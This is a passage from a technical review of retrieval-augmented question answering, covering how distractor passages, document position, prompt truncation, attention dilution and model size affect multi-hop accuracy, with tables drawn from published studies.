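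On MuSiQue, the hint raised accuracy for every model and in every position. Without thinking mode, the gain was 1.7 to 7.3 points when the gold documents were in the first third, and 7.6 to 12.1 points when they were in the middle or last third. The gain was largest where models had done worst, as we would expect if they were overlooking documents there. In a further test, a hint that named one gold document and one distractor still helped compared with no hint.

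The researchers conclude that recognition is the main bottleneck. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy was 40.5% with the gold documents alone and averaged 23.3% with 16 distractors added. The hint recovered about 10 of the 17 percentage points lost. Zhang, Meng and Collier note that this is an upper estimate of the loss due to recognition, because the hint also lets the model ignore the other documents and may make combining the facts easier.

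Llama was marked wrong on nearly 60% of the questions even when it had only the gold documents, so most of its errors have a cause other than document placement. Some of those answers were correct but worded differently from the reference, and the researchers estimate that more lenient scoring would add 8 to 15 points on MuSiQue. That would still leave many errors that better placement could not prevent.

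Position had less effect on NeoQA. Zhang, Meng and Collier suggest this is because many of its questions combine facts the model can find separately, such as two dates, whereas a MuSiQue question needs the first fact to identify the second. They acknowledge that the multiple-choice answers may also help models find the evidence. The prompts also differed, with the question before the documents for MuSiQue and after them for NeoQA, and models may simply make better use of documents close to the question. In the true-or-false experiment by Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, where the question came last, accuracy was often highest when the key paragraphs were nearest the question.

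In NeoQA, changing the distractors changed Qwen2.5 7B's score by 5 to 11 points, while changing position changed it by less than 4. NeoQA's usual distractors come from the same invented story as the gold documents. With those, the model scored between 51.0% and 53.2% depending on position. With distractors from other stories, it scored between 58.5% and 62.3%.

Thinking mode reduced the problem, but Qwen3-8B still gained 2.6 to 5.3 points from the hint on MuSiQue. On NeoQA, it generated about six times as many tokens with thinking as without.

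### Position in real search results

These experiments move the gold passages while the distractors stay in a fixed order. In real search results, distractors also vary in position, and a position that makes a gold passage easy to overlook does the same for a distractor. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten results for more than 60% of queries. The effects of position on gold passages and on distractors largely cancelled out, so position made only a marginal difference to accuracy. Reordering passages to suit the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them.

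Cancellation may be less complete for multi-hop questions. One well-placed gold passage can be enough to answer a single-hop question, but a multi-hop question requires every passage in the chain, and the later ones tend to rank low because the question doesn't describe them. If the prompt follows the retriever's ranking, a passage that is first retrieved at k = 20 appears near the end of the list, far from the passages the model has to connect it to.

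This would reduce the gain from newly complete evidence, (C′ − C)(u − v) in the earlier formula, because the reader would be less accurate on questions whose evidence had just become complete. As k increased, accuracy would then level off while the complete-evidence rate was still rising. This is an inference from the placement experiments, none of which varied k.

### Truncation and usable length

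When a prompt exceeds the context window, the software may reject it or truncate it by cutting off the excess. Cutting the end removes the lowest-ranked passages first if the question comes before them, but removes the question if it comes last. Cutting the beginning can remove the instructions and the best passages. A safer method is to drop whole passages from the bottom of the ranking until the prompt fits. Once passages are being dropped this way, retrieving more of them no longer changes the prompt.

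Many systems limit the prompt to well below the full context window to save time and money. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) studies cases where the retrieved passages exceed that limit. The step that selects text for the prompt may keep two passages that repeat each other and drop the bridge passage. Recall is measured before that step, so it would not reflect the loss. On every dataset tested, the presence of a correct answer string in the final prompt predicted F1 much better than recall did.

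That check is easy to run, but like top-k accuracy, it can pass a multi-hop prompt that is missing some of the evidence needed to answer the question. Measuring the complete-evidence rate of the final prompt would reveal this problem.

Hsia and colleagues found that cutting Llama 2's input from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 barely improved its scores, and they conclude from this that the context limit is not a key factor in configuring a RAG system. But if passages average 100 words, 2,000 tokens hold about 14 of them, so the cut would have removed only passages well beyond the number at which the model scored best. The test therefore does not measure the effect of length among the first 14 passages.

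A model can accept more text than it can use well. Mistral 7B has a window of 32,000 tokens, but in tests by Du and colleagues it lost 21 points on GSM8K with 3,750 tokens of essays, about an eighth of that window. Usable length also depends on the task. Llama-3.1 8B, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, lost 9.0 points on GSM8K with 15,000 tokens of essays, but 21.4 points on MMLU with only 7,500.

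A developer can estimate a system's usable input length by taking questions with known gold passages, adding random passages until the prompt reaches the planned length, and varying the position of the gold passages. Repeating the test with the retriever's own distractors, at the same length and with the gold passages in the same positions, would show how much of the remaining loss comes from the distractors' content.

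## How distractors break the linking of facts

In the placement experiments by Zhang, Meng and Collier, a hint naming the gold documents recovered only part of the accuracy that Llama-3.1 8B lost to distractors. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from the model linking facts incorrectly after it has found the right documents.

Language models can link two facts without writing out any reasoning. The web post *lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning* reports that models combine two made-up facts when both are in the same prompt. They start to have difficulty when the prompt contains other facts that could be linked in the same way.

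### One competing chain

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts that each contained a two-hop chain. One prompt states that a species belongs to a genus and the genus to a family, then stops just before naming the species' family. Other templates cover grandparents, countries, languages and time zones. The researchers filled the templates with invented or randomly chosen names, so the model could not know the answers from training.

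Adding a second chain built from the same template roughly halved the probability that Llama 2 gave to the right ending, whatever the topic.

For the Olympics question, such a prompt would include the statements that the 1904 Games took place in St. Louis, that St. Louis is in Missouri, that the 1996 Games took place in Atlanta and that Atlanta is in Georgia. All four are true and none connects the 1904 Games with Georgia, but a model that guesses between the two states would still answer Georgia half the time.

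With up to five chains in the prompt, Llama 2 gave the right ending about the same probability as each wrong ending, as we would expect from guessing. Guo and colleagues studied a much smaller model instead of tracing how Llama 2 produced these answers, because Llama 2's computation would involve many interconnected parts.

### From guessing to looking up the bridge

A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, processes text in layers, each containing attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and those before it, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers and one head in each.

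Every training sequence contained five two-hop chains, with each name as a single token. In the Olympics example, a sequence would include the pair "1904 Games, St. Louis" and, later, the pair "St. Louis, Missouri", with the pairs of four other chains mixed in. The last token repeated the start of one chain, here "1904 Games", and the model had to predict the end of that chain. The researchers reshuffled the names for every sequence so that the model could not memorise the pairs.

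After about 400 training steps, the model gave all five endings roughly equal probability, so it was right about one time in five. Around step 800, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect.

| Layer | While guessing | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First | Every token attends evenly to all earlier tokens | The second name in each pair stores the first name |
| Second | The second name in each pair collects all earlier first names | The query finds the name stored with "1904 Games" and copies it: St. Louis |
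| Third | The query collects the second names of all pairs | The query finds the name stored with "St. Louis" and outputs it: Missouri |

The guessing stage works by distinguishing endings from bridges. The third layer raises a name's score when it comes second in a pair and lowers it when it comes first. St. Louis comes second in one pair and first in another, so the effects cancel out. Missouri only comes second, so it remains a candidate, but so do the other four endings, because the procedure does not depend on which chain the question is about. At step 400, the information from an ending raised that ending's score by 7.14 and lowered the scores of earlier bridges by 1.55.

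After the jump, the model works through the hops in order, which Guo and colleagues call the sequential query mechanism. The other chains no longer affect its answer because their names match neither "1904 Games" nor "St. Louis".

The paper is inconsistent about the first layer. The main text describes it copying the preceding name even during the guessing stage, but the attention maps for step 400 show it attending evenly to all earlier tokens. The table above uses the account from the maps.

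Each lookup takes one layer and the initial copying takes another, so the model needs n + 1 layers for a chain of n hops. In theory, a transformer could use far fewer, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of n, but this one did not learn to. Larger models may face a related limit when they recall facts from training. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that they answer the second hop in later layers than the first, so they can use only the knowledge stored in those later layers to answer it.

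### A model with three parameters

To test whether the lookup causes the jump, Guo and colleagues built a simulation that contains the lookup but cannot guess. It has three parameters, α, β and γ, which measure how strongly the first, second and third layers do their jobs after the jump. The simulation uses an approximate version of softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights:

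S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

This is the weight on a token with score u when M other tokens have a score of zero. With N standing for the length of the prompt, the weights in the three layers are

w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(β · w₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γ · w₁ · w₂, 2N)

Here w₁ measures how well the first layer stores the preceding name, w₂ is the weight on the bridge, and w₃ is the weight on the correct ending. Training reduces a loss that depends only on w₃.

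When the researchers trained this simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly as all three parameters rose together. The early stage of partial learning had disappeared, but the sudden drop remained. They conclude that guessing accounts for the early stage and the lookup accounts for the sudden drop.

The change may be sudden because, in the equations, the third layer's score is the product of γ, w₁ and w₂. Improving one layer therefore achieves little while the other two are weak, but once all three begin to work, each makes the others more useful. However, the researchers built the lookup into the simulation, so it shows only that this mechanism can produce a jump. It doesn't rule out other ways the transformer could have produced one.

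### Training on one distracting chain

If Llama 2 was guessing for the same reason as the small model, a little training on the task should teach it to look up the bridge, and the lookup should then work with any number of chains. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts, each with the right chain and one distracting chain. The fine-tuned model gave the right ending a high probability even with five chains in the prompt.

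The model's size therefore had not held it back. The carry-over from two chains to five is also better explained by the lookup than by a trick for choosing between two endings. But the researchers inferred the mechanism from the model's answers and did not check it inside Llama 2. The prompts also contain only short, uniform sentences, so the result may not transfer to Wikipedia passages.

Other models of similar size behaved much like Llama 2 with one distracting chain. As the number of chains grew, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did better than Llama 2 at favouring the right ending, and OLMo 7B did worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models are close to the point where the lookup emerges.

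### How attention thins out

With an approximate softmax, a lookup can also weaken as the prompt gets longer. In a hypothetical example where the right token has a score of 5 and all others have a score of 0, the right token's weight is 0.60 among 100 competitors and 0.13 among 1,000. Seven passages of 100 words contain about 1,000 tokens.

| Competing tokens | One lookup | Two lookups, weights multiplied | Two lookups, first weakens second |
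|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.002 |

The third column is the product of the two lookups' weights, calculated as if the lookups were separate. The last column uses the three-parameter model, with perfect copying in the first layer and β and γ both set to 5. Its results are worse than the third column's because a weak first lookup also lowers the correct token's score in the second.

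Real models can avoid this decline because their scores are not fixed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the right token can keep its weight if its lead in score grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the example, a score of 7.3 instead of 5 would restore the weight of 0.60 among 1,000 competitors. A later layer can also amplify a weak signal. If γ were 100 instead of 5, the second lookup would give the right ending a weight above 0.99, even though the first gave the bridge only 0.13. Large models also have many heads, which can give unrelated tokens scores well below zero.

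A competing token that matches the query well is harder to overcome than many that match it poorly. A token with a score of 5 gets as much attention weight as 148 tokens with a score of 0. If one of the 100 competitors matches the query as well as the right token does, the right token's weight drops from 0.60 to 0.37. Raising both scores equally cannot bring that weight above 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing between two chains. This may partly explain why plausible distractors do more damage than random text of the same length.

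Methods that counter dilution should therefore help more with finding a fact than with choosing between chains. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, replaced softmax with a version that adapts to input length, which made models better at retrieving key information from long texts. Many such methods multiply all attention scores by a factor that grows with length, although *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different heads need different factors. This scaling leaves equal scores equal, so it doesn't help a model choose between them.

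*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) applied this kind of scaling to inputs of 16,000 tokens. Accuracy at finding one item among several similar ones rose from 92% to 98%, but accuracy at variable tracking, which involves following a chain of assignments, rose only from 17% to 19%. Dilution is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle in variable tracking. The model may never have learned to follow chains, since its scores on that task were so low.

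### The lookup in real questions

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, found that Qwen3-4B does something similar to the lookup. They searched its 1,152 attention heads for those that connect a description in the question with the entity it refers to. For the Olympics question, such a head would carry information from the mention of St. Louis in a passage to the words in the question that describe the host city. They disabled the eight best heads by replacing each head's output with its average.

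The table shows accuracy on 304 two-hop MuSiQue questions, each with two gold passages and four distractors.

| Heads disabled | Bridge described | Bridge named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 62.5% |
| The eight selected heads | 19.7% | 53.6% |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 36.1% to 38.1% | 59.5% to 61.2% |

Disabling the eight heads halved accuracy when the question only described the bridge entity, but lowered it much less when the question named the entity. The model therefore relies on these heads mainly to identify the entity the question describes. Even with every head active, naming the bridge entity raised accuracy by 22.4 points, though part of this gain may have occurred because the name made the second passage easier to find.

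Qwen3-4B identifies each bridge at the words that describe it, whereas Guo and colleagues' small transformer had to do all its lookups at the last token because the query was a single name. On four-hop questions, the third bridge was among the five highest-scoring entities 85.0% of the time when Liu and colleagues read the heads at every word of the question, but only 36.2% when they read them at the last word. Working on several descriptions at once may let a large model skip some of the layer-by-layer steps that the small one needed.

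This requires the question to come after the passages, because a token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues report in *Masking in Multi-hop QA* that this restriction, called the causal mask, can hinder reasoning across documents.

Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of distractors, so their experiment shows that the lookup matters but not that distractors disrupt it. The lookup can still work with some distractors present. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) gives one example of an attention head that stays focused on the bridging clue in a passage full of names of the same type.

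### Whether each extra hop adds to the harm

If distractors disrupt each lookup, their effect should grow with the number of hops. Suppose a model completes each hop with probability 0.6 without distractors, and distractors multiply that probability by 0.9.

| Hops | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with distractors | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.0% | 29.2% | 6.8 | 19% |
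| 3 | 21.6% | 15.7% | 5.9 | 27% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 8.5% | 4.5 | 34% |

The share of accuracy lost rises with each hop, but the number of percentage points lost falls, because the model answers fewer long-chain questions correctly even without distractors. A test can therefore appear to confirm or contradict the prediction depending on which measure it uses. The prediction also assumes that every hop has a distractor. If only one hop does, the share lost is 10% for any chain length.

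In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) gave Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, all the gold passages for MuSiQue questions and then added distractors. One distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on two-hop, 13.5% on three-hop and 14.4% on four-hop questions. A second lowered it further.

Iratni and colleagues do not say whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original score. Neither reading fits the simple model above, whatever probabilities we use. If they are shares, the model implies that losses should rise from two hops to three. If they are points, the losses could fall with each hop, but they could not halve at three hops and then rise slightly at four.

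However, one distractor makes up a third of the prompt for a two-hop question, which has two gold passages, but only a fifth for a four-hop question. The distractor may also interfere with just one hop, which would explain why three-hop and four-hop questions lost about the same, but not why two-hop questions lost so much more.

Results from Hsia and colleagues also seem to contradict the prediction. For HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the table lists the values of k at which readers scored lower than they did with no passages, even though they had the gold passages.

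| Reader | Natural Questions (one hop) | HotpotQA (two hops) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 25 | Above 50 |
| Claude Haiku | 5 or below | Between 5 and 10 |

All three readers tolerated more irrelevant passages on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions before falling below their starting scores. Hsia and colleagues suggest that several gold passages give the reader more "anchor points" before noise distracts it. The two datasets differ much less when irrelevant passages are counted per gold passage. Assuming one gold passage per Natural Questions item, Llama 2 7B fell below its starting score at 14 irrelevant passages per gold passage on Natural Questions and 11.5 on HotpotQA. The larger Llama 2 did so at 24 on Natural Questions and above 24 on HotpotQA.

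The comparison also depends on how well a reader does without passages. A reader that can already answer many of the questions has little to gain from retrieval, so a small loss can take it below its no-passage score. If it can answer fewer of the HotpotQA questions without passages, it can lose more accuracy on that dataset before falling below that score. If its HotpotQA accuracy falls below the no-passage score only after more passages are added, that is therefore weak evidence that distractors do less harm to multi-hop questions.

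### Distractors that cannot compete

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, found that models were much more resistant to irrelevant text. They gave sixteen open-weight models four rules of the form "if A then B" that linked a starting fact to a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true. They added 1 to 128 irrelevant rules to the mix.

Most models remained stable up to 32 irrelevant rules. Llama-3.1 8B was the first to show a clear drop, to 90% accuracy at 32 rules. With 20 trials per condition, that is two wrong answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. At 128 rules, three small models had the lowest score, 80%. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had already dropped to 65% at 64 rules, and the researchers stopped testing it after that.

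Unlike Guo and colleagues' distractors, these irrelevant rules use symbols that do not occur in the main chain, and they don't lead to a rival answer. The question also names the conclusion, so the model does not have to choose among several endings. In terms of the earlier calculation, the irrelevant rules add neutral tokens but few good matches.

The correct answer was also always "True", so a model could score 100% without following the chain. Another part of the experiment suggests that the models may have done this. The researchers added a rule that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. All five small instruction-tuned models scored zero, usually because they still answered "True". Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have misunderstood when to answer "Indeterminate", but the result leaves open how closely they were checking the rules.

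Every distractor test used a four-step chain, so the experiment does not show whether distractors disrupt longer chains more. In a separate test without distractors, the five small instruction-tuned models scored 100% even on chains of 128 steps. A long chain is apparently easy to follow when each rule leads to only one other.

### Distractors built to block shortcuts

The shortcuts that MuSiQue was built to prevent resemble the guessing that the small transformer learned first. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for the county where Mark Dismore was born. Given a paragraph that places the city of Greenfield in Hancock County, Indiana, the model correctly answered "Hancock County". But when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had picked the only county in the text without establishing which city he was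 born in.

This shortcut would still work if the distractors mentioned no county, so a test that used only such distractors could make the model look robust. Adding a distractor that names another county would remove the shortcut and lower the model's score, even though the model had never linked the facts.

Yun and colleagues built a dataset in which every question has false reasoning chains as well as a true one. They took MuSiQue questions, replaced the entities in their reasoning chains with fictional ones, and had a language model rewrite the gold paragraphs to match. For a question with n hops, they then generated n false chains, each diverging from the true chain at a different hop. The false chains use entities of the same type as the true ones, such as a person for a person, so a model can no longer find the answer by picking the only name of the right type.

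The table shows exact match by number of hops.

| Reader | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Share lost from 2 to 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 20.9% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 15.1% | 14.1% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 36.7% | 31.9% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 45.1% | 40.7% | 9% |

The decline matches the prediction, but longer chains also come with more distractors. If the false chains share no hops with one another, a two-hop question has three distractor paragraphs for its two gold ones, and a four-hop question has ten for its four, so the number of distractors per gold paragraph rises from 1.5 to 2.5. In the experiment by Iratni and colleagues, it fell from 0.5 to 0.25. That difference alone could explain why longer chains look more easily disrupted by distractors here than in their experiment.

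Four-hop questions are probably harder even without distractors, but Yun and colleagues do not report scores by hop for that condition. Over all questions, the false chains lowered exact match from 24.8% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 50.9% to 47.7% for Gemini. Replacing real entities with fictional ones had already lowered it by more, 10.2 points for Qwen and 8.2 for Gemini. Much of the difficulty of CRiT-QA therefore comes from something other than distractors, perhaps the loss of familiar facts or faults in the rewritten paragraphs.

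### Varying steps and distractors separately

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly, using generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem takes two to five steps to solve and contains between 1 and 15 added irrelevant quantities. In one problem, the number of shops of one kind on a campus depends on the number of another kind elsewhere. Many of the irrelevant quantities are calculated from the relevant ones, so they connect to the solution without being part of it. The researchers tested six models, including Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 100 problems per condition.

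The models wrote out their calculations, and a program counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. The researchers report that accuracy fell more steeply on problems with more steps, which supports the prediction.

The published estimate of how much more steeply errors rise with added distractors on longer problems is doubtful. It treats the error rate as roughly proportional to the number of distractors raised to a power, which for Grok-3-Beta is given as 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. With a power of 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 3.8, taking Grok's five-step error rate from 57% to more than 100%. The reported rate rose only to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which implies a power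 of about 0.13. The difference between short and long problems may therefore be much smaller than the published figures suggest.

These results also show that distractors can break a chain even when the model writes down each intermediate result instead of holding the bridge in its internal layers. Longer reasoning does not guarantee that the model will ignore distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as distractors became more similar to the question, models wrote longer reasoning and gave fewer correct answers.

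Arithmetic problems state every quantity in a short, regular sentence, whereas a retrieved passage may contain many facts besides the one needed. To test the prediction on retrieved text, researchers would need to give each hop the same number of distractor passages, keep the distractors' share of the prompt constant, and measure accuracy with and without them at each chain length.

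## Whether small models suffer more

Many of the experiments on distractors tested only small models, so they can't show whether larger ones would have done better. A single accuracy score also combines three abilities: using a passage that contains the answer, ignoring one that doesn't, and keeping a correct answer the model gives without passages. On the Olympics question, a model might miss the 75 °F in the gold passage, copy a wrong temperature from a distractor, or change an answer that was correct without passages.

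Researchers test how well a model uses evidence by supplying the evidence for questions it cannot answer alone. They test its resistance to distractors by adding irrelevant passages to that evidence. They also add passages to questions the model can already answer, to see whether it still answers them correctly. A small model may do worse than a large one on one of these tests and no worse on the others.

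### Known and unknown questions

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested five models on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. The models were SmolLM2 360M, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 8B. The four conditions were no passages, passages from BM25, passages from the dense retriever e5, and an "oracle" condition in which the first passage contained the reference answer.

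For each model, Pandey called a question known if the model's answer without passages exactly matched the reference answer, and unknown otherwise. The table gives exact-match scores on the 756 questions whose answer appeared somewhere in the collection, but the share of known questions is out of all 1,000. Llama is absent because Pandey tested it on only 200 Natural Questions items, without the oracle condition.

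| Reader | Share known | Unknown, e5 | Unknown, oracle | Known, e5 | Known, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Even with the oracle passage, the 7B model answered only 14.6% of its unknown questions. With e5's passages, its accuracy on known questions fell by 51.2 points. Larger models did better on both measures, though the 360M model's figures for known questions come from only 11 questions.

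Pandey concludes that the main bottleneck is the model's use of passages, not the retriever. The quality of the passages may well matter at every size, though, since the oracle condition preserved 7.0, 8.0 and 9.6 points more known answers than e5 at the three Qwen sizes. Pandey argues that below 7B, adding passages of any quality makes a model lose known answers, because the difference between e5 and the oracle was statistically significant only at 7B. But the 7B model also had the most known questions, which made its test the most sensitive.

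### The net effect of adding passages

Whether retrieval pays depends on how many questions fall into each group. For the 7B model with e5, Pandey calculates

net change = 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 points

Retrieval gives a small gain on the 81.5% of questions the model doesn't know and a large loss on the 18.5% it does. With the same gain and loss, retrieval would break even if the model knew 13.5% of the questions, since 8.0 / (8.0 + 51.2) = 0.135. It would therefore give a net gain on questions about a company's internal documents, about which a model knows almost nothing.

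However, the calculation takes the shares from all 1,000 questions but the gain and loss from the 756 with an answer in the collection. Pandey reports 2,588 failures in the oracle condition across the four models. This total and the published percentages are all consistent with 166 known questions among the 756 for the 7B model, or 22%. The table gives the counts derived this way.

| Reader | Known | e5: gained | e5: lost | e5: net | Oracle: gained | Oracle: lost | Oracle: net |
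|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 86 | 31 | 55 | −3.2 points | 67 | 49 | +2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 125 | 39 | 67 | −3.7 points | 81 | 57 | +3.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 166 | 47 | 85 | −5.0 points | 86 | 69 | +2.2 points |

On these questions, the net loss with e5 is about 5 points for the 7B model, and the net gain in the oracle condition is about 2 points instead of the published 4.2. The largest model loses most overall because it knew more answers to begin with, even though it kept a larger share of them. The differences between sizes are small enough to be due to chance. In a pilot with 200 questions, the order was reversed, with the 1.5B model losing 11.0 points and the 7B model losing 2.5.

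### What the oracle passages contained

Pandey's collection had 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article title. If the sampling was independent of the questions, the collection would include a given question's source article only about 2% of the time, and both source articles for a HotpotQA question about 0.04% of the time (0.02²). Yet it contained the answer to 75.6% of the questions. Most oracle passages must therefore come from other articles. Some will state the fact in question, but others will only mention the same name or year.

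For example, the 3B model declined to say who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, although the oracle passage contained the name Andrew Lloyd Webber. If that passage was about another of his musicals, the model was right to decline, because it had been told to answer from the context. Pandey found that leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed no result by more than about a point. But if unhelpful passages are as common as the sampling suggests, that check would remove only a minority of them.

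A two-hop question also needs a second fact, so even a relevant oracle passage may provide only half of the evidence. The 14.6% therefore does not measure how well a 7B model uses complete evidence. Ordinary retrieval was weak for the same reason. The top five passages from e5 contained the answer for 28.2% of questions in Natural Questions and 20.8% in HotpotQA.

Exact match lowers the scores further. Pandey's software marked "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" wrong because the reference was "Canberra". Accepting such answers would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact match also affects the known questions, because a question counts as known only if the model first answered it in exactly the reference's form. If adding passages makes the model answer in full sentences, it seems to lose answers that it still gets right.

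Some of the failures are real mistakes. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model called the peninsula "a large body of water". The wording of the prompt also doesn't explain all the failures. In the pilot, the 3B model scored 19.5% without passages and 12.0% when told to answer from them. Telling it to rely on its own knowledge when the passages didn't help raised its score with passages only to 12.5%.

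The 4-bit precision of the Qwen and SmolLM2 models is probably a smaller problem. Llama-3.1 8B ran at 16 bits and still fell from 24.0% without passages to 17.5% with passages retrieved by e5. *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2024) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of 7B and 8B models on personalisation tasks. When a 7B model did a task well, the lower precision did not impair its performance, even with more retrieved documents. The study did not test the 1.5B and 3B models, which may be more sensitive.

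### Small readers that gain from retrieval

The same Qwen2.5 models do benefit when passages are retrieved from a full copy of Wikipedia. *Search-R1* (2025) includes ordinary retrieval as a baseline, using e5 to retrieve three passages per question. The table shows exact match scores.

| Dataset | 3B, no passages | 3B, three passages | 7B, no passages | 7B, three passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10.6% | 34.8% | 13.4% | 34.9% |
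| HotpotQA | 14.9% | 25.5% | 18.3% | 29.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 24.4% | 22.6% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| MuSiQue | 2.0% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Average of seven datasets | 13.4% | 27.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% |

Without passages, the 7B model's scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are close to the 18.5% that Pandey measured, so his models were not unusually weak to begin with. The main difference between the two studies is probably the collection that passages were retrieved from. On average, passages helped the 3B model slightly more than the 7B model, and the 3B model with three passages did much better than the 7B model without any.

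Neither model gained on 2WikiMultihopQA, and both gained less than three points on MuSiQue. A single search often misses some of the information needed to answer these questions, so these results are weak evidence that the models could not have used that information. *RAG-R1* (2025) reports a similar average gain for the 7B model, from 16.7% to 27.1%, and a small gain on 2WikiMultihopQA instead of a loss.

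In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Qwen2.5 3B reached an exact match of 50% on HotpotQA questions when the search had found both gold paragraphs and the shortened prompt still contained the answer, but only 11% when the shortening had removed it. In Pandey's oracle condition, the same model answered about 20% of all 756 questions correctly. The 50% and 20% figures are only loosely comparable, because questions whose gold paragraphs are easy to find may also be easier to answer.

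### A larger reader that loses more

*Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same HotpotQA questions with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The hard distractors were the two non-gold paragraphs most similar to the question. The table gives F1 scores.

| Text supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29.8 | 41.9 |
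| Gold sentences | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| Gold paragraphs | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| Gold paragraphs and two hard distractors | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| All supplied paragraphs, usually ten | 57.2 | 58.6 |

The 8B model scored 17.3 points lower with the full set of paragraphs than with the gold sentences, and the 70B model scored 21.4 points lower, reducing the larger model's lead from 5.5 points to 1.4.

A loss in points is hard to compare between readers that start from different scores, because a weaker reader has fewer correct answers to lose. If distractors make one in five correct answers wrong, a reader that scores 80% loses 16 points and one that scores 30% loses 6. The share of the original score that remains is 0.8 for both, which shows that distractors harm them at the same rate.

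The smaller Llama also retained a larger share of its score, 0.768 against 0.732 for the 70B model. The larger model's greater loss is therefore not just a result of its higher starting point.

The retained share includes answers the models could give without any text. The gold sentences raised the 8B model's score by 44.8 points over its question-only score, and the 70B model's by 38.2. With all the paragraphs, the gains were 27.4 and 16.8 points, or 61% and 44% of the gains with gold sentences.

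These results come from one run per condition and one pair of models. In contrast, in the two-passage test by Amiraz and colleagues, a hard distractor lowered the 3-billion-parameter models' scores by about twice as many points as Llama-3.3 70B's, although all of them scored similarly with the gold passage alone. Most of the improvement in the Llama models came between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

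### Results for newer models

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) tested more recent model families on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The models reasoned about the supplied paragraphs, then gave a short answer. The table shows exact match on the 1,829 MuSiQue questions for which the prompt with distractors included all the evidence.

| Reader | Gold paragraphs | With distractors | Points lost | Share retained |
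|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.7% | 31.2% | 14.5 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 36.6% | 11.2 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.0% | 37.9% | 11.0 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.0% | 40.6% | 9.3 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.0% | 40.6% | 9.3 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.5% | 39.1% | 10.4 | 0.79 |

These models can use retrieved text. Qwen3 4B scored 3.0% on MuSiQue when given only the question and nearly ten times that when also given the paragraphs, including the distractors.

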